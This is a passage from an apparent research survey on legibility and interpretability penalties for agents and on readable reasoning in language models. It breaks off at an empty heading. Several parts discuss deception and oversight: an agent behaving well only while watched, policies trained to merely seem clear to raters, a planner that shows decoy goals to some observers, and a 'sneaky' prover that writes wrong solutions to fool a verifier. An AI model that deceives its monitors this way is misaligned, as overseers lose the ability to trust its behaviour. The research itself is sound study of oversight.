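Legibility matters when the observer doesn't know the goal. Someone who does know it may care more about whether the agent pursues it in the expected way, and the experiments of Dragan and colleagues confirmed that the two aims can conflict. Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), penalise unexpected behaviour. Their agent maximises:

J(π) − λ D_KL(p_A(τ) ‖ p_H(τ))

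Here τ is a trajectory, a whole sequence of states and actions. The agent produces trajectories with probabilities p_A, and a person expects them with probabilities p_H. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far the first distribution departs from the second, and is zero if they match. Unlike most of the others, this penalty covers whole episodes.

Nobody can write down p_H directly, since it depends on what the person wants and how they think the world works. Gong and Zhang show people pairs of short clips and ask which they would have expected more. A network learns from the answers to give each action an expectedness score, u. Training then adds λu to the reward, along with two entropy terms that follow from the divergence formula. One term makes the policy more random. The other favours places where the environment itself is unpredictable, because the agent's choices matter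 less there and a departure from expectations is harder to notice. This may have an unwelcome side effect, since the agent can lower its penalty by going somewhere unpredictable, much as the hospital robot avoided the ward.

Gong and Zhang first tested the method on four navigation tasks with simulated people who held false beliefs. On three of the tasks, the return was 1% to 2% lower than that of an agent trained on reward alone, and on the fourth it was slightly higher. The expectedness score rose a little on all four. In two tasks, the simulated person believed that the agent would slip on ice but could handle sand. The agent took the sandy road, as the person expected, when it could cross sand with some loss of return, but it took the icy road when sand would have trapped it.

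Gong and Zhang also tested a simulated car driving in sleet behind a car that suddenly slows down. Of the 14 people who gave usable training data, 12 expected the brakes to work well despite the sleet. An agent trained on reward alone swerved at once, which was the most efficient response. One trained only on people's expectations braked in its lane and came dangerously close to the other car. The explicable agent braked and then changed lanes. Eleven new participants gave it an average of 7.6 out of 10, compared with 5.0 for swerving and 5.9 for braking. The ratings measured which behaviour participants preferred, and Gong and Zhang did not ask them to predict or explain what the car would do.

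The compromise also illustrates a danger, because the braking did little to avoid a collision and mostly matched a false belief about brakes. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), an earlier paper on robot planning, raises the possibility that an agent could deceive people by conforming to their mistaken expectations or reinforcing them. For example, a driver who sees the car brake on sleet may later do the same.

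### A stated pattern of actions

Designers can avoid modelling an observer by deciding in advance what the agent's behaviour should look like. Maree and Omlin (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Your Way*, pull a policy towards a fixed pattern of actions by maximising:

J(π) − λ (1/M) Σⱼ (π(aⱼ|s) − π₀(aⱼ))²

M is the number of actions, and π₀ is the share the designer wants each action to have. In the experiment, an agent on a 6×6 grid could turn left, go straight or turn right, with target shares of 0, 0.6 and 0.4, and λ was 2. In the printed routes, the agent never turned left and reached destinations on its left by a series of right turns. Two agents were also trained together, one to avoid left turns and the other to avoid right turns, and the printed routes follow those preferences.

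Here, an agent counts as interpretable if someone can describe it in a few words, such as "prefers right turns", and know that training gave it that preference. Maree and Omlin chose a pattern that does not depend on the state so that non-experts could understand it. They hope to build financial advisers the same way, for example with a preference for property over cryptocurrency.

The formula doesn't quite express this aim, because it compares the policy with the pattern in every state rather than over the whole route. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty is 0.11 for a definite step straight ahead, 0.24 for a definite right turn and 0.51 for a definite left turn. Left turns are penalised most, but the penalty is zero only if the agent chooses at random in every state, going straight 60% of the time and right 40%. Such an agent would wander, and an observer could not reliably predict its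 next move. A penalty on left turns alone would match the description better. Maree and Omlin did not compare their agents with unregularised ones, so the loss of return is unknown. They also did not test whether people understood the agents.

The same route can score very differently under these penalties. Suppose a robot reaches a ward on its left by making three right turns. The route fits the stated pattern perfectly. It is not legible, because a visitor trying to guess the destination would probably suspect somewhere on the right at first. It is also not explicable, because a nurse who knows the destination would have expected a left turn.

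### Tests with people

The best recent evidence that a legibility term can help people comes from robots that share control with a user. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot arm that guesses which object the user wants and helps to reach it. The arm chooses each movement with a formula rather than by reinforcement learning, but its objective also combines a task term with a weighted legibility term. It maximises Q + λL, where Q rewards getting closer to the object. L is the logarithm of the ratio between the movement's probability if the user wanted that object and its probability if the user wanted the most easily confused alternative.

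In a simulation with 20 participants, two targets lay in almost the same direction. When the program paused halfway, participants said which one they thought the robot had inferred. They were right in 54% of trials with λ at 0, 96% with λ at 5 and 99% with λ at 10. The improvement is large, but participants knew which target they wanted, so some correct answers may reflect trust that the robot had understood rather than an ability to read its motion.

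More legibility was not always better. As λ increased, the average rating for intuitiveness rose from 3.9 out of 10 to 6.7 and then 8.4, but the rating for collaboration levelled off at about 7. Some participants found the robot too assertive at λ = 10. L may contribute to this because it keeps growing as the movement becomes more exaggerated. With two equally likely targets, raising the observer's certainty from 90% to 99% increases L by 2.4 but lowers Persiani and Hellström's H by only 0.1.

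Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With the legibility term, they put 27% less effort into the controls but took 12% longer to finish the task (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). Liu, Li and colleagues did not stop the real arm to ask what people had understood, or test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Every test had only two targets.

An older experiment shows that a legibility score can keep rising after observers' understanding has stopped improving. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa used a program that repeatedly adjusted a path to make its goal clearer according to an observer model. With two goals, the model always scored a path higher the wider it swung away from the wrong one. They therefore capped how inefficient the path could be, and showed 297 people videos of paths made under seven different caps. Viewers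 stopped the video when they felt sure of the goal. Legibility to viewers improved up to a cap of 40 and then levelled off, although the paths kept getting stranger up to a cap of 320.

In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of a path and guessed which goal the robot was heading for. They were more often right, and more confident, at a cap of 40 than at either 0 or 320. At 320 they were also more likely to believe that the robot was heading for neither goal. The observer model could not predict this because it did not include "neither" as a possible answer. This is a clear case of Goodhart's law, and the remedy was to measure where the model stopped matching people and prevent the program from going past that point.

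### Dependence on the observer model

A legibility score therefore means little without a description of the assumed observer, especially the goals that observer considers possible. In the earlier example of routes P, Q and R, Q was the most legible when the observer had two corners in mind, but R was when the observer also considered a third. Dragan and Srinivasa give a similar case with three goals in a row. The direct path to the middle goal is clearest, since exaggerating in either direction would suggest one of the others. A hospital robot might have dozens of possible destinations, many along the same corridor, and no early movement could single one out.

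How readable an agent's behaviour is also depends on what the observer can see. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, criticise earlier methods for assuming that the observer sees everything, when real people watch from a particular place. In one problem from *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), the observer sees only one row of a grid. An agent heading for the left-hand goal avoids entering that row at the nearest point, because appearing there would make the middle goal seem slightly more likely.

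Several people may be watching at once, and designers may not want to inform all of them. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) gives each observer a positive or negative sign. The planner makes the true goal clear to observers with a positive sign, but it can choose a path that points observers with a negative sign to a decoy. This might be useful for guarding a building, but it also means that a path can look clear to an observer and still be designed to mislead them.

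The observer's knowledge is the hardest part to model. For simplicity, Persiani and Hellström gave the observer the agent's own Q-values, so it knew exactly how valuable each action was for each candidate policy, which a real person would not know. They note that designers could use different values for the observer, but someone would have to obtain them. Gong and Zhang obtain something similar by questioning people, but they assume that watching the agent does not change what those people believe. Barnett wanted a transparency regulariser that did not need a model of how people think. Penalties on visible behaviour mostly do need one, and Strouse and colleagues, who left it out, could not ensure that a person would understand the signal.

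### What visible behaviour leaves out

Even with a perfect observer model, legibility reveals an agent's goal but not how it decides. In the tunnel experiment, the network was identical before and after regularisation, so its internals were no easier to understand. A robot that clearly heads for the pharmacy might be following a map, a painted line or the smell of disinfectant, and these would lead it to different places after a renovation. The taxi networks that behaved identically over five jobs but differently over seven would all have had the same legibility score on the five-job task.

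The candidate list also requires the designers to know what the agent is trying to do. Persiani and Hellström tell the program which policy is the true one, and H measures how clearly the agent signals that policy. If training had produced an agent that sought the pharmacy only while people were nearby, the designers would still have labelled it "pharmacy". The penalty would then make it signal "pharmacy" more convincingly. This is a serious weakness for anyone worried about a model like the one in Hubinger's example, which behaves well until it receives a rare input.

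The penalty can also be low for confusing behaviour when the agent has learned something that the person watching has not. Suppose a robot has learned that the main corridor fills up ten minutes before each change of shift, so on its way to the pharmacy it turns back towards a service lift. An observer model with the robot's own Q-values would give this a low penalty because those values are high for the detour, but a nurse who had never noticed the pattern would think the robot was lost.

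A penalty based on real expectations has the opposite fault: it penalises a brilliant move as much as a blunder if people expect neither. If they give an action a probability of 1 in 1,000, its contribution to the divergence includes −log(0.001), or about 6.9. Ignoring the entropy terms, the agent would take that action only if it were worth at least 6.9λ more than one that people fully expected. With a small λ, the agent keeps its best moves but sometimes confuses people. Increasing λ eventually limits it to what they already know how to do. In the task with impassable sand, a large enough λ would have sent the agent into the sand.

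The alternative is to change what people expect. Dragan and Srinivasa ask whether users could learn a robot's style of movement over time, and Gong and Zhang say that a deployed system would have to explain why it had gone against someone's preferences. The robot would then have to tell the nurse about the crowded corridor, because she could not have worked that out from its route.

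## Measuring interpretability with people and training on the result

Gong and Zhang asked people which behaviour they expected and trained an agent on the answers. Designers could do something similar for interpretability by measuring how well people follow a model and using the results to choose which model to keep. Researchers have tried this with prediction models. For policies, they have mostly used people to test finished agents, and those tests show that interpretability is hard to measure.

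### Response time in place of a proxy

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, replaced the usual proxy with the time people take to work out a model's answer. They looked for the model M that maximises:

p(X|M) p(M)

The likelihood p(X|M) is high when the model M fits the data X. The prior p(M) does not depend on the data, and here it is higher for models that people can follow faster. Maximising p(X|M)p(M) is the same as maximising log p(X|M) + log p(M), so −log p(M) acts as the penalty Ω.

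To estimate the prior, Lage and colleagues showed people a decision tree and the facts of one case, and asked them what the tree would predict. The score for each case was a fixed maximum time minus the average time people took to respond. The prior is proportional to the average score over a sample of cases.

Scoring each model this way required a user study, so they first filtered the models by accuracy. They trained 500 varied trees for each dataset and kept only those above an accuracy threshold, such as 95% for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. People then had to choose only among accurate models, which amounts to searching a Rashomon set.

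A statistical method called a Gaussian process further reduced the number of tests. It estimated each untested tree's response time from the times for trees that relied on the same features to a similar degree, and attached an uncertainty to each estimate. People next tested the tree with the lowest value of estimated time minus uncertainty. Suppose one tree has an estimate of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and another has 22 seconds with an uncertainty of 6. Their values are 18 and 16, so people test the second tree, which might turn out to be much faster.

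Lage and colleagues ran ten rounds on each of two datasets, with eight questions per tree. Nine people took part in the mushroom experiment and seven in the census experiment, where the trees predicted whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. Response times fell over the rounds. The search settled on the tree with the fewest nodes and shortest paths for the mushroom data, but on the one with the fewest features for the census data. The groups were too small for the differences to be statistically significant, so this is only a hint that the best proxy depends on the task.

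Simulations by Lage and colleagues support the same point more firmly. They treated one proxy as the true measure and optimised another, and the model that did best on the second sometimes ranked very badly on the first. Measuring the right quantity on a few cases worked better than measuring the wrong one precisely. They also proposed a version for neural networks, in which people would work through small trees fitted around single cases, but they tested it only with computed proxies.

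### Training a network to be easy to explain

Many post-hoc tools explain a network's output for one case with a linear formula that holds only nearby. For a house, the formula might give the change in predicted price for one more room. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, trained networks so that such formulas would describe them well. They used two measures, both lower for better explanations:

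Fidelity error = average of (g(x′) − f(x′))²

Instability = average of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖²

Here f is the network, g is the formula fitted around case x, e(x) is the explanation at x, and the averages are over random points x′ near x. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times an approximation of one of these measures.

The fidelity penalty is the error of a linear formula fitted to the network's outputs at points sampled around each training example. Unlike the path length of a tree, this penalty has a usable gradient and needs no surrogate network. The stability penalty discourages the network's output from varying much among nearby points. Plumb and colleagues used the fidelity penalty in their main experiments, on tables of data, and tried the stability penalty on images of handwritten digits. The results below come from applying LIME, a widely used explanation tool, to test cases.

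| Task | Prediction error, no penalty | Prediction error, penalty | Fidelity error, no penalty | Fidelity error, penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House prices | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| Wine quality | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 0.0025 |
| Communities | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.110 | 0.079 |
| Song release year | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.029 |

The penalty substantially improved the explanations with little effect on accuracy, which it sometimes improved too. It also made explanations more stable, cutting instability on the song data from 0.037 to 0.002. On the task of predicting hospital deaths, it at least halved the explanation errors without changing accuracy.

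Plumb and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and excluded six whose extremely long rounds looked like random clicking, leaving 54. Each person had to raise a network's predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time, and saw an updated explanation after every change. The researchers hid the feature names so that knowledge of houses would not help. People needed 8.00 steps on average with the regularised network and 11.45 with the ordinary one. When asked which network's explanations were more useful, 28 people chose the regularised network, 11 the ordinary one and 15 neither.

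This is good evidence that the proxy remained useful after training optimised it, when Goodhart's law would predict that it becomes less reliable. But the task was close to what the penalty measures, since both concern the effect of small changes to one case. A simple program that only followed the explanations also finished sooner with the regularised network. The explanations had become more accurate, but the study did not test whether people understood the network as a whole.

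Plumb and colleagues also found that small decision trees are hard to explain with local linear formulas. A tree's output jumps at each threshold, and a straight line fits a jump badly. A network that resembles a small tree could therefore do well under tree regularisation and badly under this penalty, although both are meant to make networks interpretable.

The fidelity penalty would be easy to program for a policy, but some of the nearby points might be impossible states, such as a robot halfway inside a wall. Each explanation would also cover only one decision, so it would leave out reasons that depend on events far in the future.

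### When better fidelity stops helping

Later work has tested the assumption that people understand a model better when its explanations are more accurate. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed 200 people graphs of a quantity changing over time, each with a highlighted stretch that supposedly determined a simulated AI's classification. The highlighting overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers on 20 more without feedback.

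People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but they did no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. A few predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used.

Overlap of a highlighted region differs from a tree's agreement with a policy, so these percentages do not transfer directly, but they suggest that designers could give up return for a gain in fidelity that helps nobody. Baer and colleagues also cite three earlier comparisons of explanations for image models, none of which found that the fidelity scores reliably identified the explanations that helped people most.

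### People predicting an agent's actions

The computing-time proxy that Kohler and colleagues apply to policies agrees with earlier user studies, which found trees easier to follow than networks. But those studies concerned classification models rather than agents, and Kohler and colleagues ran no new test with people. The agreement therefore does not show that the proxy can be used to predict which of two trees an operator will follow better.

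The largest test of prediction here is in *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021). In it, 231 people recruited online watched eight-second clips of a simulated car on a motorway and chose its next actions from five options. They answered four questions without help, then answered them again with a description of the car's policy. Depending on the group, the description was a decision tree, a program of if-else statements, ordinary text or text in a simpler layout.

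People with the tree did best, with an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 more correct answers out of four than the two text groups. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and one called the program "functionally useless". Those with little computing experience also predicted better with the simplified text.

All four descriptions were of the same policy, so a penalty on the number of questions in its tree would have been the same for every group, but people's performance varied with the format and their experience. A designer who trains a policy to have a small tree therefore also has to decide how to present the tree and to whom.

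Two other studies give weaker evidence. In *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2019), 20 university students worked out the decisions of scheduling policies faster and more accurately with trees than with neural networks. *ReShap* asked 50 people to trace a tree for Ms. Pac-Man in four situations, but a person can do this correctly without knowing what the tree's unnamed features mean. The feature values listed for the questions also omit the feature that the printed tree tests first, so participants may have seen a different tree.

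None of these studies compared small and large versions of the same kind of policy. They support choosing a tree over a network, at least for some readers, but they do not establish that tree size, program length or sparsity predicts how well people understand an agent. The best evidence on size is still the two small experiments by Lage and colleagues, in which different measures of size performed best.

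### People identifying goals and faults

A person can predict an agent's next action without knowing its goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, one rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving and one for losing a life quickly. They then showed 100 people a game position with an explanation of one agent's decision and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation.

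| Explanation | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence stating its next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what influenced its next action | 22.5% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The two explanations about the future did better than the two about the next action, which supports the requirement that a regulariser cover whole episodes. But people recognised only one goal well from the expected rewards, losing a life, probably because it was the only goal with negative rewards. With the highlighted images, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. These were all post-hoc explanations of ordinary networks, so the results don't show whether a regularised policy would be easier to understand.

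Finding faults is closer to an overseer's job. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people had to identify why an agent had failed after its surroundings changed. When someone had moved an object the agent needed, 86% of people with an explanation found the cause, compared with 33% of those without one. The figures were 62% and 27% when something obstructed the object, and 27% and 3% when someone had removed an object the agent did not need. The percentages are consistent with groups of 37 people with an explanation and 33 without.

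*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions and actions it makes possible. By this standard, asking people to find a planted fault in a policy would be a better test than asking them to trace a tree. But it would be harder to use in training, because someone would have to plant suitable faults in each new policy.

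### Feeling that one understands

Ratings are easier to collect than answers to test questions, but they can be badly misleading. In the study by Towers and colleagues, people rated their understanding at 3.56 out of 5 for the videos and 3.50 for the sentences about the next action, although their accuracy with the two differed by 24 percentage points. When people were very confident in an answer based on one of those sentences, they were right only 21% of the time, which is below chance.

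Other studies found similar gaps. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found that satisfaction correlated only weakly with test results, and that people were satisfied even with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but give no useful information. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so a designer could not rely on ratings to reveal poor accuracy when explanations were flawed.

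Training a regulariser on people's ratings could produce policies that only seem clear, the kind of deception ARCHES warned about. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call on researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation and to use opinions as a complement. For training, that means basing the reward on whether people make correct predictions or repairs.

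### Price and noise

Lage and colleagues first tried to recruit people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They paid $2 for a 16-question quiz and tested two trees, one with moderately long paths and one with long paths. The average response times were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, with standard errors of 3.0 and 2.3, too close to distinguish the trees. The medians were in the opposite order, at 26.9 and 30.3 seconds.

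With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three seconds would require about 370 people per tree, or roughly $740. Lage and colleagues estimated that a full search with their smaller samples would have cost around $1,000, and decided it was not worth it. They switched to a fixed group of machine learning students and researchers who took every quiz. This reduced the noise because each person's speed was compared with their own speed on other trees, but it also made the search favour trees that suited experts.

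People also improve with practice, which is a problem for repeated tests. One person who took the same quiz ten times became about two seconds faster. That speedup was small compared with the differences between trees in this experiment, but it could matter in a longer one.

A reinforcement-learning run may update its policy many thousands of times. Even at $100 per test, having people score 1,000 versions would cost $100,000 for a single value of λ. Designers could train a network to predict people's scores, as Gong and Zhang did with expectations, but the policy might then exploit the network's errors.

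Designers could reduce the amount of human testing by training the policies first and testing them with people afterwards, as Lage and colleagues did. They could train perhaps 20 policies with good returns, using different penalties and values of λ, and ask people to predict the policies' actions and find their faults. The results would guide the choice of regulariser, but human responses would not be part of the regulariser itself. This puts much less optimisation pressure on the test than scoring every update would, though it helps only if at least one of the policies is readable. The participants should be the people who will work with the agent, since a decision tree that is clear to a programmer may confuse a nurse.

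### Language models as judges

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) scores policies written as programs using language models, which can answer thousands of test questions. One copy of GPT-4 explains the program in plain language, and another tries to rebuild it from the explanation alone. A third checks that the explanation does not simply spell out the code. The score is how similarly the original and rebuilt programs behave, taking the best of five attempts.

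Bashir and colleagues tested the score on programs that play a strategy game, and it fell as they added more useless lines to the programs. They found a similar result with short C programs, using winning entries from a contest for obscure code as the unreadable versions. This shows that the score responds to deliberate obfuscation, but no people read the programs. They also warn against using the score as a training objective, because the explainer might start hiding the code in its explanation.

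A judge does not have to match people's scores exactly if it ranks models in the same order. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compare this to a pair of faulty thermometers that can still tell which of two rooms is warmer. Let μᵢ and μⱼ be people's average scores with explanations i and j, and let εᵢ and εⱼ be the amounts by which the judge's scores differ from them. The judge is certain to preserve the order if:

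|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

In one human study, people taught with counterfactual explanations scored 63.6% on a test about blood alcohol, and those taught with causal explanations scored 61.4%. A judge that overestimated both scores by 10 points would still rank them correctly, but one that overestimated only the causal score by 3 points would reverse the ranking.

Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models against five human studies, none of which involved an agent's policy. The models' rankings tended to agree with people's, but the agreement was often uncertain. In a study where 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a classifier, 12 of the 14 models leaned towards the human ranking, but Kenny and colleagues could rule out zero correlation for only five. They intend such models to complement user studies. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models to predict a classifier's answers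 from explanations, takes the same position.

The argument about rankings works best when the explanations are of clearly different types. Training would mostly compare a policy with a slightly altered version of itself, so the true difference would be tiny and even a small error by the judge could reverse the order. A judge that can choose between a tree and a paragraph of text may therefore still not provide a useful gradient.

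On narrower tasks, models can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *RouterInterp* (2026) found this on 150 examples in which two people and a language model judged whether explanations of a network's components fitted pieces of text. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) used a stricter test of whether the model could stand in for any one of the human annotators. Its model judge passed this test on 100 examples, with three graduate students as the annotators.

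Simulating a person's behaviour seems harder than judging whether a description fits. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did not accurately reproduce the behaviour of 30 people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones from four countries and concluded that the simulated users were unreliable substitutes when testing agents.

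A model that judges policies must also share people's limitations. A capable model may easily trace a tree with a thousand questions or do the 32 multiplications in the LunarLander policy. If it scores both as perfectly readable, training on its scores won't reward simplifying them. Bashir and colleagues also warn that a model may know more about a game than the beginners who are supposed to learn from the program. Better models could therefore be worse stand-ins for people, unless designers limit their time or knowledge to match real users.

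To validate a judge for training, designers would need to test it and the intended users on the same policies and questions, and compare their mistakes as well as their average scores. The policies should include close variants and some already optimised against the judge, because agreement on ordinary policies is weak evidence of agreement on these. After training, a new group of people would have to repeat the test. If the judge's score had kept rising but people's predictions had not improved, the designers should go back to an earlier version of the policy, much as Dragan and Srinivasa limited how far their robot exaggerated its movements.

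## Rewards for readable reasoning in language models

Language models are now the largest setting for interpretability regularisers. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning on long problems in mathematics, programming and other fields, and the models' chains of thought are text that people can read. The text so far is the state, each action adds one token, and the reward usually comes at the end, when a program checks the answer. A designer who wants readable reasoning can score the text and add the score to that reward, without the surrogate network that tree regularisation needs.

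Training can produce too many long chains of thought for people to score, so a formula or another model has to do it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from DeepSeek, describes a training run of 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or over 5 million chains of thought. Late in the run, a single answer could be 65,536 tokens long.

A chain of thought also explains less than a small policy such as a decision tree. The tree gives the action for every state, whereas a chain of thought explains only one answer, and a slightly different question may produce quite different reasoning.

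### A reward for using one language

DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, rewarding only correct answers and a fixed format that separated the reasoning from the answer. The researchers put no other constraint on the reasoning because they thought human patterns of thought might limit what the model could discover. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the reasoning was hard to read, and some chains of thought mixed Chinese and English.

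For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

The penalty Ω is therefore the share of words in other languages. DeepSeek added the reward directly to the others, so λ is 1. If a correct answer adds 1 to the reward, a model that is right 80% of the time and writes 95% of its words in English has an average reward of 0.80 + 0.95 = 1.75. A model that writes only in English and is right 75% of the time has the same average. Removing the 5% of foreign words therefore raises the total reward as long as accuracy falls by less than 5 points.

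In practice, the weight of language consistency relative to correctness varies, because the training algorithm compares each answer with others to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. On an easy question, all 16 answers in a group may be correct, so their rewards differ only by language. If half are 98% English and half are entirely English, the two halves get scores of −1 and +1, the same as if half the answers were wrong and the language did not vary.

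### What the reward costs

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give scores for each stage of training in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of their paper published in *Nature*. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics competitions, a set of graduate-level science questions and a programming test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad 2024 | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
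| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| After training on example reasoning | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The final model does worse than R1-Zero on the olympiad and science questions and better on programming. These differences do not measure how much the language reward reduced performance, because the training stages changed several things at once. Before training with the reward began, the model had learned from thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, and Guo and colleagues attribute the early drop in reasoning to the small size of that dataset. The examples probably also account for some of R1's readability.

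In a separate experiment, described in the paper's supplement, Guo and colleagues trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without the reward. The language consistency of the model's reasoning gradually declined without the reward but stayed stable with it. With the reward, the model performed comparably in mathematics and slightly worse in programming. The supplement shows these results only as curves, so the exact loss is unclear, but it was evidently small. Guo and colleagues consider it acceptable because people prefer readable text. The experiment did not measure whether people could follow the reasoning better.

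Rewarding a model for keeping to one language can lower its accuracy, partly because mixing languages can help it reason. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed languages in 77% of its answers to Chinese versions of 500 mathematics problems. Some switches were practical. For example, the English word "undefined" is a single token, while each of its two Chinese equivalents takes two tokens and is more ambiguous. When the researchers blocked every English word, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. A reward would probably lower accuracy by less, since a model can adapt to it during training. The same block improved results on questions from the Chinese university entrance examination.

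Other languages show a similar pattern. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites findings that confining a model to the language of the question lowers accuracy on tasks that need a lot of reasoning but helps with questions about culture. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), reasoning only in Korean was clearly less accurate. Reasoning in English while keeping names, quotations and key terms in Korean usually beat both single-language options. A Korean reader who knows English might find that mixture clear, but DeepSeek's formula would penalise it. *x1* (2026) suggests that mixing could guide the design of rewards, which might mean rewarding it instead of penalising it. The evidence for this is thin. On one multilingual mathematics test, answers that mixed languages more than before brought a net benefit of 0.85%, compared with 0.11%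 for those that mixed them less.

### What a word count leaves out

The language reward helps someone who knows the target language read the words. It does not measure whether the sentences make sense, whether any steps are missing or whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer. A chain of thought that repeated "wait" a hundred times would score 1. Padding would also raise the score. A chain of thought with 90 English words and 10 Chinese words scores 0.90, and adding 100 words of English filler would raise that to 0.95. The accuracy reward discourages padding only if the padding makes the answer wrong.

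The reward formula also counts words rather than language switches. On the Chinese mathematics problems, Li, Xin and colleagues found that R1-Zero switched languages an average of 0.21 times per problem and R1 4.39 times, although DeepSeek had introduced the reward to reduce mixing. Yet only 0.38% of R1's tokens were in the other language, compared with 0.82% for R1-Zero, so R1 was more consistent by share of text, which is close to what the reward measures. The researchers warn that their results may differ from DeepSeek's because they always took the model's most probable next token.

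Whether a language is readable depends on the reader. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 may reason and respond in English when a question is in a language other than English or Chinese.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A year earlier, OpenAI had tried a more ambitious measure, based on whether a weaker reader can tell if a solution is correct. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. The model became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible.

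They then trained two models in alternation, a strong "prover" that writes solutions and a much smaller "verifier" that judges them. In each round, the verifier first learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. The prover then trains in two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it should write incorrect solutions that do so. The next verifier's training data includes these new solutions, so it learns to catch subtler errors.

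Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in the batch. The most successful version of the prover's reward was:

- V′, if the solution scored above average and was correct or incorrect as the role required
- −V′, if it scored above average but did not fit the role
- −1, if it scored below average

A helpful prover gets −1 for a correct solution that the verifier scores as less convincing than most, which pushes it to write clearly. Tree size and word count are fixed measures throughout training, but here each round updates the verifier with examples that fooled its previous version, which makes it harder to game.

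The researchers then gave 75 paid reviewers 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper, and kept 15,983 of their judgements. When the prover was trained only for correct answers, reviewers became slower and less accurate as its training went on. With the helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and much more often correct, though less often correct than those of the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

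This is good evidence that training against a model judge can help people, at least on easy problems with known answers. It does not show that people understood how the prover reached its answers. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check a solution, from an account of how the model reasoned. A model could find an answer by one method and write a clean proof that uses another, and the proof would still pass.

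The results depended on the size of the verifier. Training went well when the verifier had used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computation. A verifier that had used a ten-thousandth made training unstable and led to poor solutions. One as large as the prover led to accurate but hard-to-read solutions, perhaps because the prover could anticipate the verifier's mistakes. The settings may explain some of these differences, since the researchers did not tune them for every size. But the hard-to-read solutions also fit the concern that a very capable judge is a poor substitute for people.

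### Measuring readability across models

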